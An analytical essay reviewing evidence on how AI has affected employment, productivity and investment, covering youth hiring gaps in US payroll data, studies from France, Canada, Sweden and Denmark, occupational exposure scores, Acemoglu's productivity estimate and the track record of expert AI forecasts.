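Interest rates look like a weak explanation for the gap. The occupations most sensitive to them, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure, and the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall. This test is imperfect because its measure of sensitivity comes from the years before 2020 and mainly captures industries that produce goods. Overhiring in technology doesn't explain the gap either, since leaving out computer occupations or technology firms barely changes it.

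Education is a much bigger problem. Holding it constant halves the gap, but that result is difficult to interpret. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so exposed jobs are largely graduate jobs. If young graduates are struggling for some other reason, such as what they missed during the pandemic, the smaller estimate is closer to the effect of AI. But AI may hurt graduates because it is good at the kind of knowledge people learn from books and courses. In that case, holding education constant removes part of AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

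A general slump in hiring could also hurt young people in exposed jobs, even if AI had no effect. US employers have been both hiring and firing less since 2022, which protects people who already have jobs but makes it harder for others to find one. Exposed jobs often require a degree, so many people first look for one at 22 or later. A warehouse worker of that age may already have had a job for four years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that this could contribute, but find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds.

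Employment in exposed jobs was also on a different path before ChatGPT. During the pandemic, young people's employment in these jobs rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic rise and had already happened by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. A return to normal can't explain the remaining 17, which took relative employment well below its 2018 and 2019 level.

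The gap may be smaller nationally than at ADP's clients, which tend to be bigger than the average employer. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was only 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, with an interval that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in ADP's data. The two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They disagree most about education, health care and public administration, where young people's employment grew faster in exposed jobs than in unexposed jobs in the government survey, but slightly slower at ADP's clients.

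Young people who would once have gone to a bank or a software company may have found office jobs in hospitals and local government instead. If so, ADP's data exaggerate the national loss. A change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may also have hidden part of the gap, which is 4.7 points in the raw counts of respondents instead of 2.2. Either way, AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some US office industries, but 19% would be a poor estimate of how much it has reduced young people's employment in exposed jobs nationally.

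### Firms that adopted AI and evidence from other countries

According to AI World, Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum (2025) compared firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't, using the records of 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to build AI into its operations. From the first quarter of 2023, adopters' hiring of junior staff slowed sharply while their senior employment kept growing.

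The early date is a reason for doubt. Even GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and few companies could have reorganised their work around ChatGPT within a few months. Firms may have stopped hiring juniors because they expected AI to replace them soon, which would be an effect of AI but not of what it could do at the time. The kind of company that advertised for AI specialists in 2023 may also have already been cutting junior jobs for other reasons.

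French data show a similar pattern in hiring without an obvious loss of jobs. In *Generative AI*, published by the Banque de France in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Fewer contracts ended too, and firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment. If hiring and departures fall by the same amount, a firm's headcount stays the same, but young people looking for work have fewer openings.

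In Canada, there is less evidence that AI is responsible. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* covers a Statistics Canada study from November 2026. *AI on the Horizon*, by the Canadian research organisation Signal49, also draws on Statistics Canada's findings. It reports that hiring fell whether or not jobs were exposed to AI, and that almost 90% of firms that had adopted AI reported no change in employment. The exception was jobs that involve a lot of coding, where hiring fell substantially. An earlier Statistics Canada study, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026), lists other possible causes of recent trends, including adjustment after the pandemic, rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States.

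Young Canadians' difficulties mostly fit these other causes better than AI. *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) attributes more than 89% of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring, as one would expect if AI were replacing beginners. But the trouble is worst among teenagers, whose unemployment rate was above 20% by mid-2026, and they rarely have the office jobs most exposed to AI. The Bank of Canada found that since 2019, finding work has become harder for unemployed people in exposed occupations relative to those in less exposed ones, but that period includes three years before ChatGPT.

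A weak economy and AI may both be affecting hiring in Sweden. *Generative AI is making it harder for young people to get their first job* (Örebro University, 2026) reports that researchers at the university and the institute Ratio link the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to the economy. Within AI-related fields, though, young people are finding it harder to get jobs while employment of older workers rises.

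Danish records allow a more direct test because researchers can match workers' reported use of AI to their actual pay and hours. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard did this in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), with surveys of about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations. They compared changes in pay and hours between chatbot users and non-users, and between workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that did not. They found no significant effect in any occupation and ruled out average effects larger than 1%, although users saved about 3% of their time. This is the most precise result against a large effect, but the surveys took place in 2023 and 2024, when most people used AI as a chatbot and agents could do little office work. Comparing employed people could also miss those whom firms never hired.

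### The mix of occupations

If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, the jobs that people do should be changing unusually fast. The Budget Lab at Yale tests this with a dissimilarity index, which measures how many workers would have to change occupation to restore an earlier mix of jobs. If *s* is the share of workers in each occupation, the index is

½ × the sum over all occupations of |*s* now − *s* then|.

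For example, if bookkeepers fell from 5% to 3% of all workers and carers rose from 5% to 7%, the index would be 2%. Halving the total change avoids counting each move twice, once in the occupation that shrinks and once in the one that grows.

Yale's researchers compare how the mix of occupations has changed since ChatGPT appeared with how it changed after earlier technologies such as the computer and the internet. According to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*, they found in October 2025 that the mix was changing somewhat faster than in the past, but that the difference was small and had begun before AI was in widespread use. Their article for Brookings says they also found no movement of workers out of the jobs at greatest risk of automation, which they had expected to see if AI were taking over jobs at scale. An update that Fortune (2026) covered in February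 again found "stability, not major disruption", and Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports much the same result from a later update.

This is strong evidence against mass displacement, but only weak evidence about smaller changes. The index doesn't account for age, so it stays at zero if a firm replaces five junior programmers with five senior ones. Even the whole shortfall of young workers in the ADP data would move the index by less than one percentage point. The Yale and Stanford findings therefore don't contradict each other, though newspapers often cite one to rebut the other.

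### Investment, output and productivity

AI has had a much more visible effect on investment than on employment. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) puts US spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of gross domestic product (GDP). He analysed the figures using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy.

The construction boom by itself has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%. Spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds to the GDP of the countries that make it. Rising share prices of AI companies have also made people richer and more willing to spend. Together, the boom and the higher share prices have raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

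GDP growth from building data centres isn't evidence that AI is doing people's work, because construction adds to GDP and pays wages even if the data centres turn out to be useless. Some of the money might otherwise have been invested elsewhere. Private investment other than in data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and spending on factory construction fell by 22% in a year. In Furman's model, one reason is that extra demand pushes up interest rates when the economy is near full employment, which discourages other building.

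Productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better sign of whether AI is doing useful work. US productivity growth has risen in recent years, but Carollo and colleagues conclude that the rise mostly began before generative AI spread and that AI appears to have contributed little so far. Furman thinks AI is starting to raise productivity a little but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

A small effect is what one would expect from the amount of time people spend using AI. If a share *a* of working time involves AI and AI makes that work *s* times as fast, output per hour rises by *a*(*s* − 1), provided people spend the time they save on other work. For the 5.7% of working time at the end of 2025, this gives:

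| Uplift while using AI | Gain in output per hour | Per year over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 0.2% | less than 0.1 points |
| 1.2x | 1.1% | 0.4 points |
| 2x | 5.7% | 1.9 points |

The first two rows use the uplifts from METR's trial of software developers in late 2025. Nobody could reliably detect gains that small in national figures, because productivity growth often changes by a percentage point or more from year to year for unrelated reasons. A 2x uplift across all AI-assisted work would have been hard to miss, so most users probably gained much less than that up to the end of 2025, or spent part of the time they saved on something that doesn't count as output.

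National statistics may also miss some of the gain. If a free chatbot helps a teacher plan better lessons in the same number of hours, measured productivity doesn't change. But if AI replaced paid work on a large scale, the statistics would miss little of the gain, because firms would produce the same goods and services with noticeably fewer hours.

### How large an effect the data could miss

The employment data rule out the forecast that AI would displace a large part of the office workforce by 2026, but they are too imprecise to rule out smaller losses that would still matter a great deal to those affected. In the ADP data, the estimated gap for workers aged 35 to 40 is almost exactly zero, but its 95% interval runs from about −6 to +6 percentage points, so one in twenty of them could have lost their jobs to AI without producing a clear result. Humlum and Vestergaard's 1% limit is much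 tighter, but it applies to Denmark and to older AI systems.

Total employment is even harder to interpret, because AI affects it in both directions. Furman estimates that the boom has lowered US unemployment by 0.3 percentage points. If firms had replaced a similar number of workers with AI over the same period, the two effects would roughly cancel out in the national unemployment rate. Over a longer period, higher productivity might also lead firms to sell more and hire more. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), a review by the French Treasury (DG Trésor), describes the net effect as still uncertain for this reason.

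Payroll records also leave out freelancers. A company can replace an outside illustrator or translator with AI by not offering them another project, which involves no layoff and leaves its headcount the same. Software engineers on permanent contracts are much easier to count, which may be one reason so much of the debate is about them.

Most of this evidence predates the latest systems. The French business survey ended in early April 2026, Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June, and the ADP data end that month, only four months after Claude Opus 4.6 was released. A company that bought agents that spring would barely have finished one round of graduate hiring since.

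## Estimates from job descriptions

Most well-known figures for how many jobs AI puts at risk come from job descriptions, not employment records. Researchers list the tasks in each occupation, judge which ones a machine could do or speed up, and add up the results. The method's main advantage is that researchers can use it before AI has changed anything. But the results depend heavily on what the raters believed about machines at the time.

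### How to calculate an exposure score

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) introduced a rating rule that Anthropic and others have since built on. A task is exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, with no loss of quality that the recipient would notice. Human raters and GPT-4 separately sorted tasks into three groups. E0 tasks are not exposed, E1 tasks are exposed with a chatbot alone, and E2 tasks are exposed only with extra software built around the model.

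The table applies the rule to a hypothetical dental receptionist job with five tasks. Core tasks get twice the weight of supplementary ones, as in the original study.

| Task | Type | Rating | Weight | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering patients' emails | Core | E1 | 25% | 10% |
| Booking appointments | Core | E2 | 25% | 15% |
| Helping patients at the desk | Core | E0 | 25% | 60% |
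| Writing reminder letters | Supplementary | E1 | 12.5% | 5% |
| Restocking the waiting room | Supplementary | E0 | 12.5% | 10% |

The E1 tasks add up to 37.5%. Eloundou and colleagues call this score α and treat it as a lower bound. Adding the E2 task at half weight gives their main score, β, of 50% here. Adding it at full weight gives the upper bound, ζ, of 62.5%. The half weight is a rough, unmeasured allowance for the cost of building the extra software.

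None of these scores measures the share of labour AI would save. The three exposed tasks take up only 30% of the receptionist's time, so if AI halved that time, it would save 15% of the working day.

The choice of score matters just as much for national figures. In the human ratings, the share of US workers with at least half of their tasks exposed is about 3% using α, 19% using β and 49% using ζ, and the 19% became the headline figure. About 15% of all tasks were directly exposed, rising to between 47% and 56% with extra software.

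The ratings are also not very reliable. People and GPT-4 agreed 81% of the time on whether a task was directly exposed, but each rated about 85% of tasks as not directly exposed, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time by chance. They agreed more closely on whole occupations. Eloundou and colleagues warn that their human raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations. The method also ignores how important each task is to the job, which is why barbers came out with fairly high exposure.

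### Why the estimates run from 9% to 47%

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, of the University of Oxford, estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. With a group of machine-learning experts, they judged whether each of 70 occupations, taken as a whole, could be fully automated. They then fitted a statistical model relating these judgments to nine traits, such as how much dexterity, originality or negotiation an occupation requires, and used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. Occupations that scored above 70% accounted for 47% of employment.

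Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people in the same occupation do different tasks. Using data on individual workers, they found that only 9% of jobs in 21 countries were automatable. The share ranged from 6% in Korea to 12% in Austria. A 2018 study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) took a similar approach. According to beSpacific, it found that 14% of jobs in 32 countries had at least a 70% chance of being automated and another 32% had a 50% to 70% chance.

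Osborne and Frey (2018), in *Automation and the future of work*, doubt that truck drivers' tasks vary enough to explain such a large difference. They also point out that the 9% estimate used workers' sex, education and income as inputs, so an accountant's job looks safer if the accountant earns more. Even where tasks vary, firms can simplify them to suit a machine.

The 70% threshold probably explains a lot of the gap between 14% and 47%. Frey and Osborne's model gave most occupations either a high or a low probability of automation. The OECD's probabilities were closer to the middle, with a median of 48%. Suppose one model gives half of all jobs a 90% chance of automation and the other half 10%, while another gives every job 50%. The average risk is the same in both, but with a 70% threshold the first model puts half of all jobs at high risk and the second puts none there.

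All three estimates also rely on the same 70 labels for information about what machines can do, so comparing them reveals a lot about the statistical methods but very little about whether the experts judged the machines correctly.

Frey and Osborne found that workers in exposed jobs tended to have less education and lower pay, and thought that highly creative occupations were unlikely to be automated for decades. A decade later, Eloundou and colleagues found more exposure in higher-paid jobs, especially those that involve writing or programming. New technology can therefore change how occupations rank by exposure, as well as total exposure.

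### How technical potential became a forecast of job losses

In March 2023, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could automate a quarter of US work tasks, according to The National (2023). The share was 46% in administration and 44% in law. They also estimated that about two thirds of US occupations were exposed to some degree, and that most of these had 25% to 50% of their workload exposed.

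| Estimate | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | US employment in occupations with more than a 70% chance of being automatable | 47% |
| Arntz and colleagues, 2016 | Automatable jobs in 21 countries, allowing for differences within occupations | 9% |
| OECD, 2018 | Jobs in 32 countries with at least a 70% chance of automation | 14% |
| Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 | US workers with at least half of their tasks exposed (β) | 19% |
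| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | US work tasks that AI could automate | 25% |

None of these estimates set a date for the jobs to go. Frey and Osborne wrote in 2013 that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and in 2018 that their study "wasn't even a prediction". The 2018 description is a little too generous to the original paper, which also said that the jobs were potentially automatable over "perhaps a decade or two" and described its probability scale as a rough timeline. Journalists who forecast job losses for the 2020s or 2030s based those dates on the paper but left out its caveats.

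Goldman Sachs's best-known figure changed in a similar way. Its report said AI could "expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation", as quoted in ETCentric's *300M Global Workers May See Jobs Impacted by AI*. In The National's account, AI "could cost the world" that many jobs. But if 1.2 billion full-time workers could each hand a quarter of their work to AI, that would also be equivalent to 300 million full-time jobs, even if they all stayed employed.

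The bank separately estimated that AI could replace 7% of US jobs, according to RTTNews' *Generative AI Could Impact 300 Mln Jobs*, far below the two thirds of occupations with some exposure. In *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023) expected AI to raise global GDP by 7% "eventually", depending on its capability and how fast people adopted it. "Eventually" could mean 2030 or 2060, so the weak effects on jobs and output up to 2026 are not evidence for or against the estimate.

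### Acemoglu's productivity calculation

The economist Daron Acemoglu, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did set a period. In 2024 Acemoglu estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and capital used, over the next ten years. The calculation multiplies four numbers:

productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks exposed to AI × share of those worth automating × saving in labour costs × labour's share of costs

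*AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) gives Acemoglu's inputs as 19.9%, 23%, 27% and 57%. Multiplying the first two gives 4.6% of tasks. Multiplying the last two gives a saving of about 15% on each of those tasks, slightly more than the 14% Acemoglu uses. In Fortune (2024), Acemoglu put the result at 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.06% a year.

The 19.9% comes from the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. The 27% is the average of the gains in the early studies of professional writing (40%) and customer support (14%).

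The weakest input is the 23%, which comes from a study of computer vision. The study found that at current costs, AI would be worthwhile for US firms in only 23% of the vision tasks it could do. Aghion and Bunel point out that keeping this figure for ten years assumes AI gets no cheaper. If computing costs fall by 22% a year, as they have recently, the share rises to about 50%, and if they fall by half each year, it reaches 80%. Computer vision may also be a poor guide to the cost of a chatbot, which a firm can start using without building its own system.

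The table shows how Acemoglu's estimate changes with other input values that Aghion and Bunel consider. The first row is slightly above his 0.66% because it uses their rounded inputs.

| Inputs | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu's | 0.7% |
| Labour saving of 40% | 1.0% |
| 50% of exposed tasks worth automating | 1.5% |
| 60% of tasks exposed | 2.1% |
| 80% of exposed tasks worth automating | 2.5% |
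| 60% exposed, 50% worth automating, 40% saving | 6.8% |

The share of tasks worth automating can change the result most, closely followed by the share exposed. Aghion and Bunel prefer the last row, which gives 0.68 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's figure. Their full range is 0.07 to 1.24 points. The 60% is also a weak input, because it comes from a study that rated workers' abilities instead of tasks and did not measure shares of GDP. OECD economists who started from Acemoglu's approach got 0.3 to 0.9 points a year, according to an abstract quoted by himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か?*.

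Anthropic (2026) used the same kind of calculation in its January Economic Index report and estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. Its measure is broader than Acemoglu's because it includes the effect of extra investment, but most of the difference between the two estimates comes from the assumed speedups. *AI Economics* (2026) finds that both calculations cover just under a fifth of the wage bill, but Acemoglu assumes speedups of 1.2x to 1.6x and Anthropic assumes 9x to 12x. Anthropic also has no separate step for cost, reasoning that people who already use Claude for a task have decided it is worth it.

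Speedups of 9x to 12x are hard to believe as averages for real work. Claude estimated how long each task would take a person alone and how long it took with AI, and users had chosen which tasks to bring. When Anthropic allowed for tasks on which Claude fails, the gain fell to between 1.0 and 1.2 points. It falls to between 0.6 and 0.8 points if the slower tasks in a job also hold up the rest, as when a teacher plans lessons faster but spends just as long in the classroom.

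The estimate depends even more on a less visible choice, which is how often a task must appear to be counted. Anthropic included only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in a million conversations, and it chose that cut-off because theresulting estimate matched an earlier one. Including every task that appeared at least 15 times would have raised the estimate from 1.8 to about 5 points a year. Because this choice can nearly triple the estimate, there is reason to doubt the precision that a figure like 1.8 implies.

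#### The inputs after two years

Acemoglu's 4.6% already looks too low. One panel found that AI was involved in 5.7% of working time at the end of 2025, although some of that use may not have been worth its cost. The 27% saving, however, may be too high for much ordinary work. Putting the 5.7% into Acemoglu's formula with the time savings from METR's late-2025 trial (4% for new participants and 18% for returning ones) gives a gain of 0.1% or 0.6%. The gain in the first two years may therefore have been anywhere from a small part of the ten-year total to nearly all of it.

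The bigger problem is that the calculation uses ratings of early-2023 models for a period ending in 2034. Time horizons on software tasks have since grown from minutes to many hours. Better models can expose more tasks and make more of them worth automating.

Acemoglu has hardly changed the estimate. In June 2026 it was about 0.55% over the next decade, with about 5% of tasks profitably automated (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). Acemoglu argues that most studies test AI on easy, well-defined tasks, and that huge gains from automation would need something close to artificial general intelligence. Epoch AI's tests, in which even the best models fell short of its staff standard, support the first point. But they are weak evidence about what AI will do in 2034, and an estimate for a whole decade has to allow for improvement.

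National productivity figures can't settle the dispute yet. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson estimates that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade, according to Fortune (2026). If AI caused half of that 1.3-point difference, its contribution in one year would roughly match Acemoglu's total for ten years. aleximas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, also sees signs of an effect from AI in the revised data. The Federal Reserve economists' later review attributed little of the rise to AI.

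### Do people use AI more in exposed jobs?

Exposure scores have predicted well which tasks people use AI for. Anthropic matched conversations with Claude to Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 ratings and found that 97% of use was on tasks rated as exposed. Directly exposed tasks accounted for 68% of use, though they make up about 15% of all tasks.

This success is less impressive than it sounds because Claude works mainly with text and code, so it was unlikely to get many requests about manual work such as unblocking a drain. The test also leaves out exposed tasks for which nobody uses AI, and there are many of these, even in computer and mathematical occupations.

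Anthropic's January report found that Claude had been used for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs, up from 36% in earlier work. That figure combines several reports, so it can't fall, because a task still counts if people tried Claude on it once and then gave up.

The same report estimated how much of a working day Claude could complete successfully. It weighted each task by the time it takes, how often workers do it and how often Claude succeeds. Data entry workers ranked near the top, even though Claude covered only two of their nine tasks, because one of those two is entering data from documents. Claude covered half of microbiologists' tasks, but they ranked lower than that share would suggest because it did not cover the laboratory research that takes up most of their time.

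Anthropic (2026) surveyed about 9,700 Claude users on how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own. On average, their estimates were above what Anthropic had observed people using Claude for and below the theoretical figure. Estimates were higher in occupations with higher exposure scores. People with at least 15 years' experience gave estimates about 10 percentage points lower than those in their first year, perhaps because they knew more about the parts of the job that no task list includes. The sample leans heavily towards people who find AI useful, and about 30% of respondents worked in computing, compared with 4% of US workers.

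### Did exposed jobs disappear?

Exposure scores have a much worse record of predicting changes in employment. *Behind the headline number* compares Frey and Osborne's scores with changes in US employment from 2013 to 2018, and advises against relying on them to predict job losses. It especially criticizes the subjective decisions about which occupations were fully automatable. Frey and Osborne's estimate mentioned a decade or two, so five years is a short test, but the occupations with the highest scores should have begun to shrink first.

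An earlier study used a similar method and identified about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to offshoring. Anthropic notes that a decade later most of those jobs had healthy employment growth.

Osborne and Frey cite better precedents. In 1960 the economist Herbert Simon argued that computers would take over routine work that follows clear rules, and jobs with many routine tasks did decline from 1980. They also suggest that someone rating jobs in 1900 might have put the automatable share near 47%. More than 40% of the workforce was in agriculture then, and less than 2% is now. These examples support the idea that what machines can do is some guide to future jobs. But they involve waits of 20 years to a century, and successful predictions are easier to find in hindsight.

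People can also keep doing a job for years after machines become able to do it. Frey and Osborne's experts had labelled waiters' work as not automatable, but the statistical model classified it as automatable. Osborne and Frey think the model was proved right when a restaurant chain without waiters opened in 2016. The chain showed that a restaurant could operate without waiters, but most restaurants still had them.

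Since ChatGPT appeared, the most exposed US occupations have not shrunk overall, and the shortfall among young workers is largest where people hand whole tasks to Claude. How people use AI therefore seems to matter more than exposure alone. Anthropic found something similar in the US government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034. Projected growth was 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 points of observed coverage, while it did not correlate with the 2023 ratings alone. But those projections are forecasts, so agreeing with them doesn't prove that a measure is accurate.

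Exposure can't establish whether employment in an occupation will rise or fall. Eloundou and colleagues deliberately counted both tasks that AI would help with and tasks it would take over. The effect on jobs also depends on which tasks remain. In Anthropic's data, Claude covers the more skilled parts of a travel agent's job, such as planning tours, and leaves ticketing and collecting payments. For property managers, it covers routine records and leaves negotiation. One economic theory that Anthropic considers predicts that travel agents' wages would fall and their numbers would grow, because more people could do the remaining work. It predicts higher wages and fewer workers in property management, even if AI can do just as much of the work there.

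## Expert surveys and forecasting panels

Most exposure scores have no dates attached, so it is hard to say whether they were right. In surveys and forecasting panels, people estimate when AI will be able to do something and how likely that is, so anyone can check their answers later. Researchers have surveyed AI scientists, economists, the public and superforecasters, who have top records in forecasting tournaments that mostly cover geopolitical and economic questions. Most of these groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Their employment forecasts were more accurate, with most groups expecting little change by now.

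### Four surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016 the research project AI Impacts has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals. The most recent took place in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums them up as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The table shows the years by which respondents to the first three surveys gave even odds of HLMI (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people) and FAOL (the same for every occupation).

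| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Grace and colleagues had also widened the survey from two publication venues to six, but researchers from the old and new venues gave similar answers, so the wider pool doesn't explain the change.

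Predictions for particular tasks seem to have moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 were expected earlier in 2023 than in 2022 and 11 were expected later, for an average of one year earlier. But many of these tasks were already expected fairly soon, so the two shifts are closer in proportion than they look. If a task was eight years away in 2022 and its predicted date then moved one year earlier, it was six years away in 2023, a quarter less. HLMI went from 37 years away to 24, about a third less.

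The dates also depend heavily on how the question is worded. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The other half gave its chance of arriving within 10, 20 and 40 years. In 2023, the respondents who gave years put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Both figures are lower than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast, so the wording can't account for the move to earlier dates.

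It matters even more whether the question is about tasks or occupations. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the raw answers from 2023:

| Machines can do | Median wait until a 50% chance | Median chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every task (HLMI) | 20 years | 30% |
| Every occupation (FAOL) | 70 years | 2% |

Depending on the question, the typical researcher gave a 50%, 30% or 2% chance that machines would be able to do all human work by 2043. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the differences between these answers are purely a framing effect. The order of the questions may have contributed. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents had to name an occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable, which may have made them less likely to give an early date for all jobs.

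Adamczewski combines both questions and gets a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The researchers also disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the chance by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. News reports have mostly quoted only the HLMI date, 2047, leaving out both the disagreement and the effect of the wording.

The earliest date in the 2023 results is 2027, with a 10% chance of HLMI by then. HLMI is very unlikely to arrive by that date because it includes physical work, but its absence would be consistent with a 10% forecast.

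### Milestones in programming and mathematics

The surveys also covered narrower milestones, which are easier to score. The 2023 survey had 39 of these tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it in less than a year, whether or not the lab chose to. Respondents gave all but six tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years. The tasks they expected to be feasible by 2028 included fine-tuning a language model without human help and building a payment-processing website from scratch.

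AI has probably passed both milestones already. Fine-tuning a small language model is one of the seven problems in RE-Bench, and by the end of 2025 the best system's average score on RE-Bench was above the human experts' baseline. By November 2026 the best models could complete software tasks that take a person about a working week. The two predicted dates were a little late, but the forecasts were not bad, since about half of events should happen before their median dates if those dates are well judged.

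The forecasts for mathematics were much worse. In the December 2024 survey, the median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054 (Benjamin Todd, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

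In 2023, survey respondents put solving a Millennium Prize problem among their most distant milestones, along with proving publishable theorems and wiring a house. They may have based this on how rarely people solve such problems. But computers can check proofs, and AI has improved fastest on work that computers can check.

Other forecasters did little better. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, asked when AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. The median expert put the chance at 10% by 2027 and, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), 60% by 2040. Todd, a panel member who was more optimistic than most about AI progress, put it at 7% by December 2027, having thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Eric Schmidt,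 a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict the result, in a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts made predictions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change and tried to persuade each other. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that resolved first. The table shows the probabilities participants gave to results that AI later achieved.

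| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave these four outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from the superforecasters. The experts' forecasts were clearly better, although they still gave each outcome less than a 50% chance.

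Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate, partly because the experts also expected faster progress in climate technology and were wrong. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million tonnes from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts also expected the cost of green hydrogen to fall further than the superforecasters did, but it stayed well above both forecasts. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the experts' advantage on AI came from knowing the field and how much from a general tendency to expect fast change.

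Individual participants in both groups were much more accurate than a sample of the educated public. But they didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. The simple rules did well because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On AI benchmarks, a forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate.

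### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Respondents to an AI Digest survey were about right on benchmarks. The publication invited its newsletter readers and followers on X to forecast where AI would be at the end of 2025, and got 421 usable responses. According to Epoch AI, 73% of the respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half of all respondents expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys did.

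| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score, late 2024 | Median forecast | Result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 1 equals the human experts' baseline | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 real software problems in Python | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
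| OSWorld | 361 simple jobs on a computer, such as adding page numbers to a document | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The RE-Bench result comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems, and a rival model might have scored higher. Forecasters were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, partly because companies tune their models to it and partly because scores on other benchmarks had climbed quickly once they started rising.

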